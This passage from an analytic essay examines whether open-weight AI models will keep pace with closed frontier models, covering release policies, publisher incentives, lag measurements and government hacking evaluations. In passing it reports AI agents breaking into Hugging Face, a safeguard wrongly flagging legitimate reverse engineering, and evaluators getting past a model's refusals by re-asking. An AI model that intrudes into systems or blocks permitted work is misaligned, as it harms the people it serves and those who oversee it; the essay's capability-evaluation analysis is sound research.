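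Comparing an open model with a closed one also leaves out supervision. The owner of a closed model can detect misuse and cut off the user. The marginal risk of publishing an equally capable model is therefore the difference in risk between supervised and unsupervised access, which could be large. The argument that publication adds little marginal risk is strongest when a comparable open-weight model is already available, because people can already use that model unsupervised.

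Defenders can use the new model too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate, because the safeguards on Claude models had wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack. In *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*, Metz describes how the security firm Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in real networks. These cases weaken the argument for withholding models on cybersecurity grounds, but they don't address Amodei's point about biology, where the defender may need years to use what the model provides.

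DeepSeek's new policy shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, DeepSeek set these conditions in December 2026:

| Capability of the new model | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Risk analysis, strict mitigation, a test without guardrails and explicit approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
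| At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek can show an adequate safety margin |

The last row comes close to making the second route company policy. But all three levels are relative to other models, so a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier never reaches the last row, however dangerous its models become. The middle row still requires it to consider the dangers and could stop a release, but the presumption against publishing applies only to a company that has caught up completely. Once somebody else publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek can release anything weaker under the first row.

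### Every capable publisher would have to stop

The second route's greatest weakness is that a single release is enough to supply everyone, even if the argument from danger convinces most publishers. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Suppose several people want the same good outcome, and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. Each estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own estimates, the person who most overrates the benefits decides for the whole group. A harmful step therefore becomes more likely as the group grows, even though everyone in it means well.

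Suppose that five publishers of open models can each build a dangerous model, and that each is 80% likely to withhold it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five withhold is 0.8^5, or 33%. A dangerous model would therefore probably become available to everyone, even though each publisher would probably withhold its own. For an even chance that all five withhold, each would have to be 87% likely to do so.

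The publishers' decisions are unlikely to be fully independent. They can all read CAISI's and AISI's results, and an attack with an open-weight model would frighten all of them at once. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that frontier developers and government institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern. The table gives the chance that all the publishers stop under different assumptions, with each publisher 80% likely to stop in every row. In the middle row, there is a 50% chance of a scare that stops them all, and each is 60% likely to stop if there is no scare.

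| How publishers decide | 2 publishers | 5 publishers | 10 publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| With a 50% chance of a shared scare | 68% | 54% | 50% |
| All the same way | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the same scare affects all publishers, their number hardly matters, and the forecast depends mainly on whether the scare happens. The second route is therefore plausible, but its timing is very hard to predict, because open releases could continue normally for years and then stop within weeks.

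Shared reasoning can also lead publishers to keep releasing models. When one company releases a dangerous model, the marginal risk of the next release falls, and the others have less reason to hold back. The bottom row of the table shows a 20% chance that no publisher stops, compared with about 0.03% for five independent publishers. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement. A publisher that saw four capable rivals withhold their models should suspect that it has underestimated the danger. But it might equally conclude that the rivals were protecting their sales, or see a chance to win their users.

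A substantial reduction in open replication would fulfil Cottier's forecast, even without a complete stop. If the five publishers decide independently, there is a 74% chance that at least four withhold the model. If one publisher remains and is as strong as the others, people can still download a model of the same capability, but they have fewer to choose from. If it is a year behind the others, the lag grows by a year, and the second route will have reduced open replication without ending it.

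A common rule could do more than a shared scare, because it could make each publisher more likely to stop as well as making them stop together. Publishers could write the rule themselves, as Seger and colleagues recommended in calling for common standards on which parts of a model to release. A rule that a government imposed on unwilling publishers would fall outside the second route.

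## The case that open replication will continue

The leading publisher of open-weight models has changed at least twice since Cottier made his forecast, but releases have continued. Meta led with its Llama models until DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024. Cloutier and colleagues give V3 a composite benchmark score of 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, a closed model OpenAI released seven months earlier. By the summer of 2026 Z.ai and Moonshot had the strongest open models. People who expect open replication to continue think new companies will keep taking the lead, because publishing suits many companies and training a model near the frontier costs much less than running a large AI business.

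### Lambert's bets

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on the open Olmo models at the institute Ai2 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes the fullest case of this kind. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, published in February, Lambert (2026) wrote that by far the most likely outcome was that the best open models would keep lagging the best closed ones by six to nine months. He did not expect them to catch up without a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold cut in training costs. He thought such an innovation would most likely come from China, because Chinese labs build openly on each other's work.

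A month later he was more pessimistic, writing in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that the gap was "more likely to grow than shrink". He argued that distillation was getting harder because newer models gain much of their skill by practising long tasks in simulated environments, which a lab can hide far more easily than a model's answers. He also expected the leading labs to move into fields such as law and health care, where the training material is not on the public web.

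His list of predictions from April, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), combines the two views. He predicts that open labs will keep pace on well-established benchmarks because they have plenty of talent and enough compute. Closed labs will pull ahead in work that those benchmarks measure badly, such as helping a professional who brings a new problem every hour. Closed labs already have many such users and may be able to train directly on their feedback. Open models could therefore stay a few months behind on these benchmarks while the difference in usefulness grows.

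Lambert admits he is surprised that the closed labs' much larger compute budgets had not given them a growing lead by April. He also disputes the most extreme version of the first route, writing in Interconnects in June that it is an exaggeration to claim that self-improving AI would give closed labs an unassailable lead.

He also bets that bans cannot work in practice. If the United States banned open models above some amount of training compute, another country would eventually train and publish one, and it would reach Americans with less oversight. Lambert (2026) added in *6 months to live for open models* that criminals could easily use a model that only one country had banned, so only a global agreement could cap open models. This argument is good against an American ban but weaker against a Chinese one, because most of the strongest open models come from China and another country would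 need developers of similar quality to replace them.

### Why companies give models away

"Very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build open models," Interconnects conceded in March. Most publishers of open models hope to gain indirectly. With one good release, a little-known company can win users quickly, without a sales force or advertising campaign, and impress investors. Lambert thinks Chinese labs work hard on benchmark scores partly because they need to look close to the frontier to raise money.

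Publishing a model's weights also helps a company that has too few chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines and serve the customers Moonshot could not. This also suits customers, because companies facing rising AI bills do not want to depend on one or two vendors, according to Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026).

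Nvidia benefits from open models because the smaller companies that run them have to buy chips, whereas OpenAI and Google are large enough to design their own. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi makes this point in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* to criticize Nvidia's high-minded language about openness. But because the motive is selfish, it is likely to last even if enthusiasm for openness fades. Cloud companies can have a similar motive. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a Chinese strategy of giving the weights away and selling the services and equipment around them.

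Governments have reasons to encourage open replication. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* argues that each foreign installation of a country's model draws developers and technical standards towards that country. Outside developers who are drawn in by a release write tools and improvements that its publisher did not have to pay for. Lambert adds that smaller nations that want their own AI will probably have to start from open models, so they have an interest in continued releases.

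Some publishers also defend openness on principle. In an internal memo of July 2026, Tang Jie of Z.ai wrote that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible and that real safety comes from wide participation and oversight rather than technological barriers. The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* points out that his company's models have spread worldwide because they are free, so he benefits from this position. But he wrote the memo while Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, which suggests he was willing to argue for openness when it was politically awkward.

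In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons. But he worries that a few private companies will decide who may do frontier research, because he thinks safety depends on many people being able to find mistakes. He wants public and charitable money to pay for a shared research institution with frontier-scale compute. He concedes that it would never match the largest labs' budgets, and he rejects openness "at all costs".

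AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) goes further, arguing that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when evidence makes them confident of a risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. It treats developers' safeguards as one protection among several, since banks can block payments and laboratory suppliers can control dangerous materials. But the essay also relied on the claim that the best models of August 2025 gave wrongdoers only negligible help, which the hacking tests of 2026 make much harder to defend.

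Most of these motives can be satisfied by publishing a strong model that isn't the developer's best. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, a stronger, closed model. A company that wants to attract developers, sell chips or gain national prestige can often do so by releasing weights that are some months behind, while charging for its newest model. These motives are therefore better evidence that open releases will continue at a steady lag than that open models will catch up completely.

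### Who pays

Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. Lambert replies that training a model near the frontier, but not at it, costs relatively little compared with deploying AI on a large scale. A developer pays for training once, but the cost of answering customers recurs every day and grows with their number. A closed lab bears all of that cost, while an open publisher can leave much of it to cloud companies and to users with their own hardware.

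A company that sells what those users need can easily afford the training. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) gives Nvidia's data-centre revenue as $89 billion for a single quarter. If staying near the frontier cost $2 billion a year, that would be about 0.6% of annual data-centre sales at that rate. If half of each extra dollar of sales were profit, open models would pay for themselves by raising those sales by 1.1%. If the cost rose tenfold, they would have to raise sales by 11%, which would be much harder to justify to a board.

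Such a sponsor can also disappear suddenly. Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia for 33 years and championed open models, resigned on 12 November 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, called this a major setback and expected Huang's generous funding to end, even though Nvidia still has the same financial interest in open models. Nvidia's spending includes a $6 billion licence for technology from the startup Poolside and investments in two other model developers, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to *Jensen Huang’s Resignation Raises Questions Over Nvidia’s Open AI Strategy* (Jolyen, 2026). Nvidia has announced no change to its policy, and one employee said work on its own Nemotron models would continue.

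One argument is that other sponsors would step in if the current ones stopped, and Meta's return offers a rough test of it. In October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open, which Lambert ranked above GLM-5.2, released in June, and below Kimi K3, released in July. This put Meta's open model three to four months behind the best Chinese ones. If every Chinese publisher stopped and Meta kept up that pace, the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured would grow to seven or eight months. Open developers would still meet Cottier's one-year standard, but they would depend on a company that keeps its strongest models, the Muse Wonder series, closed.

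Money alone may not produce a replacement. Asked why nobody had spent a few billion dollars on an American open model better than Kimi or DeepSeek, Dylan Patel, the chief executive of SemiAnalysis, answered, "It's not money, it's talent, man." Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had all regularly fallen behind the best Chinese labs while spending more. His objection is strong against a new sponsor that has to build a team from nothing, but weaker if the sponsor takes over funding for a team that already works well, such as Moonshot's, which Patel considers about as skilled as the American labs.

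The number of possible sponsors is hard to judge. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#22)*, saw a growing and more varied set of organisations releasing models of all kinds, but the set may be shrinking near the frontier. Lambert's reasons for thinking so are training costs, departures from open labs and the pressure to charge for models, according to 4o4 AI's *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, a summary of an April post by him. In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (2026), he proposes that a group of companies jointly pay for a basic set of models used across industry. Nvidia had already started such a coalition, but it provided most of the support itself.

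If five sponsors were each 50% likely to give up by 2030, and decided independently, the chance of losing all five would be about 3%. The main weakness of this argument is that rising costs would affect all of them, so their decisions would not be independent. The AI Frontiers essay concedes that if progress depends on sheer scale, only firms with a lucrative business elsewhere may be willing to share their models, "and even then perhaps only for a time".

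Publishers are responding by finding ways to charge. Moonshot kept Kimi K3.1 Pro to itself for about two weeks before the weights were due. Meta requires any company that deploys Muse Spark Open and makes more than $20 million a month to get a separate licence. Moonshot and Z.ai also sell coding subscriptions. Demand for these is high even though the models are free to download, because most people prefer a cheap finished service to running a huge model themselves.

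Nobody knows yet whether this income will keep up with costs. Lambert bet in April that Chinese open labs could run into funding difficulties by late 2026, and that weaker models would follow three to nine months later. Z.ai, however, has so far raised billions and listed its shares in Hong Kong. In July, Lambert observed that the number of developers able to train such models had not "(yet)" dropped as the required investment rose.

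### The scare that Lambert expects

Even Lambert, the main advocate of open models, wrote in November that a major hack driven by a popular Chinese open-weight model was a matter of "when, not if", and that one strong Chinese release could set off a political crisis. Either event would lead to the second route if publishers reacted by withholding their best weights.

He thinks the harm would be manageable. In October he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April, because Z.ai had since published the comparably capable GLM-5.3 and little had visibly changed in more than a month. Companies with much to lose also have more resources than most attackers, so they can adopt open models for defence faster. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities then came to light, and by the end of the month he was "nervous" about the claim. He guessed,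 with little confidence, that people had used closed models to find most of the flaws. A month without a disaster is weak evidence, since attackers may take longer to put a new tool to use.

### Equal scores and unequal usefulness

Critics of this case object that open models match closed ones on benchmarks but perform worse in practical use. Lambert largely agrees. He thinks even the best open labs tune their models slightly towards benchmarks, and that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores. Businesses trying to build products with open models told him that closed models were still better at most things.

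Lambert replies that many jobs do not need the best model. A company that wants to automate a repetitive task looks for a model that does it well enough and rarely replaces it, because setting up a new one is expensive. A small open model might do such a task ten times as fast for a hundredth of the price. He therefore expects open models to win a growing share of this work, even if professionals keep paying for closed assistants.

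Whether the leaders' capabilities will keep spreading is separate from this commercial question, and the answer differs by field. Lambert expects open models to stay close in coding, where developers have public code to train on and can check automatically whether a program works. He is less confident about office work, and open models are already further behind on scientific tests. These differences matter for fears of misuse because hacking draws heavily on coding skill, so it may be among the first abilities to spread, even while open models remain mediocre at legal work.

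### Forecasts with numbers

FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) gives the most precise forecast. The company, which uses AI to research forecasts, asked in mid-2026 whether an open-weight model would rank alone in first place on a major aggregate leaderboard for at least 25% of the days in 2027, counting a tied day as half. Its main reference was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, on which the best closed model then scored 60 and the best open one 51.

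In *Prediction* (2026), Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, instead extended a trend line. The lag on the same index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024 and, on that trend, would reach zero in December 2026. Dborin doubted this projection. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months. Most of the improvement had come from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two.

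| Forecaster and date | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert, February 2026 | How far the best open models will lag the best closed ones | Six to nine months is by far the most likely |
| FutureSearch, mid-2026 | An open-weight model alone in first place for at least 25% of days in 2027 | 13% |
| FutureSearch, mid-2026 | An open-weight model briefly in first place in 2027 | Roughly 35–45% |
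| Dborin, mid-2026 | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index reaches zero | 3 December 2026, if the trend holds |
| Dborin, mid-2026 | Average lag over 18 benchmarks | Flat at just under five months, if the trend holds |

FutureSearch's two figures imply that an open model that reached first place would have about a one in three chance of holding it for a total of 91 days, as the question requires. The median leader has kept first place for only about seven weeks. A low probability on this question is only weak evidence against open replication, because replication does not require first place.

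Such forecasts depend heavily on the choice of test. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro placed about fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, close to what Dborin's trend line predicted. Days later, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a version that gives more weight to scientific and office work, and eight closed models scored higher than Kimi on it. Lambert thought the old version had made open models look better than they were. He still expected Z.ai and Moonshot to make substantial gains on the new version with their next releases, within two or three months.

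## How far behind open models are and whether the lag is growing

Open-weight models needed about two years to match GPT-3. In 2026 most measurements put them between three and ten months behind the best closed models. Nearly all of that improvement had happened by early 2025, when DeepSeek published R1. Since then the lag has grown by some measures and shrunk by others, and estimates depend more on the method than on the date.

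### How the count works

Raschka measured the lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over the years, unlike the better-known Intelligence Index, whose tests change from version to version. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so by 3 December, when Kimi was still the best open-weight model, it had reached 93 days.

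The gap, by contrast, changes only when somebody releases a better model. It was 31 points on 3 December, when Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The size of a gap also depends heavily on the test. In early 2025 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's o1 had beaten Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and by 29 on hard mathematics problems. Gaps on such tests shrink as the leader approaches 100%, because only the follower still has much room to improve.

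The lag grows between releases, so it is lowest at release. If an open model is *L* days behind at release and stays the best open model for *T* days, the lag peaks at *L* + *T* days and averages *L* + *T*/2. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights around the end of July. If no other open model overtook it in the 14 weeks before K3.1 Pro, the lag reached about 190 days on 3 November and fell to 64 the next day. The average over those weeks would have been nearly five months, compared with two to three months if measured only at the two releases.

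The result also depends on which publishers are included. The best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier. Excluding Chinese publishers would have almost doubled the lag that day.

### One model, several lags

TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported in late 2024 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out. Raschka puts the same model 71 days behind at its release. Both figures can be right because Llama caught up with several closed models at once. It was the first open model to match GPT-4, and it also matched a score that no closed model had reached until OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

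On a third measure, Epoch AI rated the open model Llama 3.1 405B level with the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

The 16-month figure is the most relevant to someone worried about a particular dangerous ability, because it measures the time from the first closed model with that ability to the first one anyone can download. It is also the closest to Cottier's one-year standard, which open models failed to meet on GPT-4. The 71-day figure is better for judging how near open publishers are to the current frontier.

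The measured lag also depends on when two scores count as equal. For its May 2026 measurement, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. This rule is generous, because an open model that is probably worse can still count as having caught up, and it gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag was six months.

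A rough calculation supports the six-month estimate over the four-month one. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at that pace. Raschka's figures are also more comparable to the six-month estimate, because neither method allows a margin for error.

### The measurements so far

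The table gives the main estimates of the lag in general capability. Mozilla based its estimate on data from METR, an organization that measures the length of the tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it.

| Source and date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate in TIME, late 2024 | Time for open models to match closed ones on technical benchmarks | About one year |
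| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average over the ECI scores that open models had reached, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3); gap of 7 points |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Daily average on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule; gap of 8 points |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Trend lines fitted to METR's task lengths | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Lag at release | 71 days |
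| Raschka, DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Lag at release | 130 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3, July 2026 | Lag at release | 95 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Lag at release | 64 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Lag at release (not the best open model) | 175 days |

Some of the drop in Epoch AI's estimate, from a year to about three months, comes from a change in method that loosened the definition of catching up. In October 2025, Epoch AI counted an open model as level when the difference in scores was not statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2 counted as having matched GPT-4 with 125 points against 126.

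The later rise from about three months to four is just as uncertain, because four months is well inside the interval around the October figure. The earlier calculation also left out levels that only closed models had reached, while the daily average includes the time spent waiting for open models to reach them. Epoch AI called the new figure only slightly larger.

Mozilla's fit suggests that the lag is shrinking. The length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, which can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. But Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and developers who catch up partly by copying will probably slow down as they have less left to copy.

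A similar projection by Dborin had the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index reaching zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka found a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index that same day. The two indexes differ, so this doesn't strictly refute the projection, but Dborin's own doubts about it look justified. An online essay, *How far do open weights trail the frontier* (2026), had found a similar conflict between indexes in June. Its plot of leading open models' lag on the ECI had a noticeably different curve from one based on the Artificial Analysis index, where the lag fell sharply at the end. The essay suggests that statistical assumptions may explain the difference. The ECI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can account for easy tests on which every strong model scores near the top.

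### Tests that developers cannot practise on

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train models on very similar tasks. Cloutier and colleagues describe model makers building practice environments that closely mimic the benchmark tasks, then improving the model until its score rises. The model may learn something useful, but its score improves more than its general ability. Epoch AI warns that this probably makes its four-month figure an underestimate of the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen.

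Open models may lag much further on private benchmarks than on public ones. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks put the lag at roughly four to six months on the nine public ones and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The lag on both kinds was shortest around January 2025, when R1 appeared, and had grown since, which is the clearest evidence that open models have been losing ground.

Factors besides tuning could also explain why the lag is longer on private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies that promise to keep no data, and small faults in the hosting can lower the scores. The private tests also include more of the hard reasoning problems on which open models do badly. A few closed developers have had some access to supposedly private questions, which would exaggerate the lead of closed models.

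Results on WeirdML, a private benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, are even less favourable to open models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), an analysis by the benchmark's maintainers, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model but did not match it on these problems. Neither did R1's May 2025 update or the other Chinese models of that summer, so the lag was at least 11 months and still growing when the analysis came out. The analysis tentatively concluded that the gap was not shrinking. WeirdML is a single narrow test, but few developers would have had much reason to tune their models for it.

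New kinds of test may give a similar check before developers have had time to tune models for them. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* includes a September 2026 test of whether models can reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. Another study on the list, from August 2025, found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year. This lag is a better guide to what individuals can run themselves, since the best open models need far more hardware.

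The lag also varies by type of work, according to figures Mozilla collected in September. Kimi K3 ranked first in a public ranking of website code and was within half a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at working in a computer terminal (88.3 against 88.8). But Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points in professional office work. Under the standard Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable's work in about 63% of comparisons. Open models also did much worse at finding several facts hidden in a text of a million tokens (word fragments). DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41% of them, compared with 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released two months earlier. The companies that sell the models ran most of these tests.

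If developers tuned their models equally hard every year, public tests would understate the lag by a similar amount each time, and the trend would still be visible. Tuning could hide a growing lag only if it became more intense or more effective over time. The comparison of 17 benchmarks shows no sign of this, because the public and private results followed much the same trend. But developers also train on the general kinds of task that private tests contain, so even the estimate of eight to ten months may understate the lag on ordinary work.

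### The British study of hacking

The most detailed government measurement of the lag concerns computer attacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

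The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code. A technically minded novice could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight normally require at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. But with only eight tasks at the top level, the study could easily have missed a difference there. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

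The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself on a simulated network. The main example, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

The open models did worse here. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was never a leading model in hacking. Results on AISI's other simulated networks were broadly similar. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not carry out a long plan. The networks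 have no active defenders, so the results don't show what a model could do against a well-protected company.

At list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, also open. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. But it warned that the result does not predict how long the next lag will be. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and neither open model in the study had matched them. Outsiders cannot easily check the improvement since 2025, because the older figure comes from AISI's internal evaluations and the two ranges overlap.

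Other testers have reached similar figures:

| Source and date | Best open models compared with closed ones at hacking |
|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, April 2026 | About 5.7 months behind |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months behind |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind |

The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In the same study, Lyptus found that giving GPT-5.3-Codex five times as many tokens raised the length of task it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus measured. An attacker could therefore make up for some of the lag by running a cheap open model for longer, although extra tokens don't always help, as when GLM-5.2 stalled on AISI's network.

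Epoch AI's figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, which could mean that the April models had opened a new lead, but could equally reflect a difference between the two sets of tests. In Anthropic's own test of working attacks, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos, and in November the testing company Vals found another small difference. According to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, DeepSeek's model completed 73% of the tasks on two simulated corporate networks, compared with 81% for Daybreak, a model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. Converting these score gaps into months would require knowing when earlier closed models reached the open models' scores.

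### Three eras of catching up

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each covering one cycle in which a closed laboratory jumps ahead and others catch up. They think it is a mistake to look for one trend across all three, because developers create each benchmark to separate the models of its time, and it stops being useful once every good model scores near the top. They therefore use a different set of tests for each era.

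| Era | Closed model to match | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months, as implied by the halving described below |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 months |
| Agents, 2025 onwards | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents, 2025 onwards | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

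They conclude that the time taken has halved with each era. The opening gaps in the first two eras are not comparable because they were measured on different tests. The first, 35.8 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, came from tests that included school mathematics and short programming exercises. The second, 12.1 points, came from tests that included competition mathematics and obscure doctoral-level questions.

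The halving depends on which model starts the third era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the first reliable agent, although Cloutier's team found that GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the time fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third.

The closed laboratories also sped up. By SemiAnalysis's count, the leaders released a new model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives the number of closed releases that went by before an open model matched the first one, which was about 2.4 in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 to 3.6 in the third. By this measure, open developers have not become faster, and much of their apparent acceleration could come from the whole industry moving faster. But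 each release may be a smaller step than before, so months are still the better unit for someone waiting for a capability to spread.

### A cycle or a trend

The three eras cannot prove that the lag moves in cycles, because the method almost guarantees that it will appear to. Cloutier and colleagues start each era, and switch to new, harder tests, when a closed laboratory makes a breakthrough, so open models are bound to be behind at that point. Even if open developers always took four months to copy a model, the gap would widen with every big closed release and then narrow.

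A single scale covering all three eras is a fairer test, and one cycle is clear on the ECI. Open models were level with the leaders in the summer of 2024 and fell behind when OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September. The start of the agent era is much harder to see. Epoch AI describes the frontier as rising in a straight line since September 2024, with no sudden jump that would have left open models behind. The ECI may miss some of what makes a good agent, and for now the evidence for a second cycle depends on the choice of tests.

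Analysts disagree about how long open models took to catch up in the reasoning cycle. Raschka's index gives R1 a lag of 130 days, or just over four months, which matches the time since OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. SemiAnalysis treats the updated R1 of May 2025 as the model that caught up, and gets 8.5 months. On WeirdML, open models had still not caught up after 11 months. These results differ by more than any change in the lag that analysts have reported since.

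Raschka's figures don't show a clear trend either. Excluding Ergo, which was not the best open model, leaves four selected releases, with lags at release of 71, 130, 95 and 64 days. A straight line through them falls by about 8 days a year, but with so few releases the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 85 days a year to a rise of about 70.

The trend is clearer over a longer period. Open models took 23 months to match GPT-3 and about 16 to match GPT-4. For closed models released since September 2024, most estimates of the lag are between four and ten months, counted from release rather than from the end of training. Even on private benchmarks, open models are now within Cottier's one-year limit, though only by a few months, and they may have missed it on WeirdML in 2025. The first half of his forecast has therefore held up well. There is little evidence that the leaders are already pulling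 away, apart from the slow growth of the lag in the comparison of 17 benchmarks.

If closed models began to pull away from open ones, the change would be hard to detect at first. Suppose AI researchers doubled the leader's rate of progress, and the lag therefore grew by about 2.4 months a year, as in the earlier calculation. In Raschka's figures, lags at release vary by about 35 days around their trend. With four record-setting open releases a year, it would take nearly a year and a half of data to distinguish that growth from chance. A decline that began in December 2026 would probably still be in doubt in December 2027, when Cottier's five-year period ends.

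## Whether copying makes up for less compute

Open publishers have stayed roughly four to ten months behind the leading labs with perhaps a tenth of the compute. If they do this mainly by copying, the leaders could extend their lead by making copying harder, as several are now trying to do. In the earlier formula for the lag, *k* is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and *m* is how much more the follower gets out of each unit of compute. Copying affects the forecast through *m*.

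### The size of the disadvantage

The figure of a tenth comes from Epoch AI, which compared Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 with the combined spending of Zhipu and MiniMax. If the two Chinese companies spent equal amounts, Anthropic outspent each of them by more than 20 to one. OpenAI outspent them by even more.

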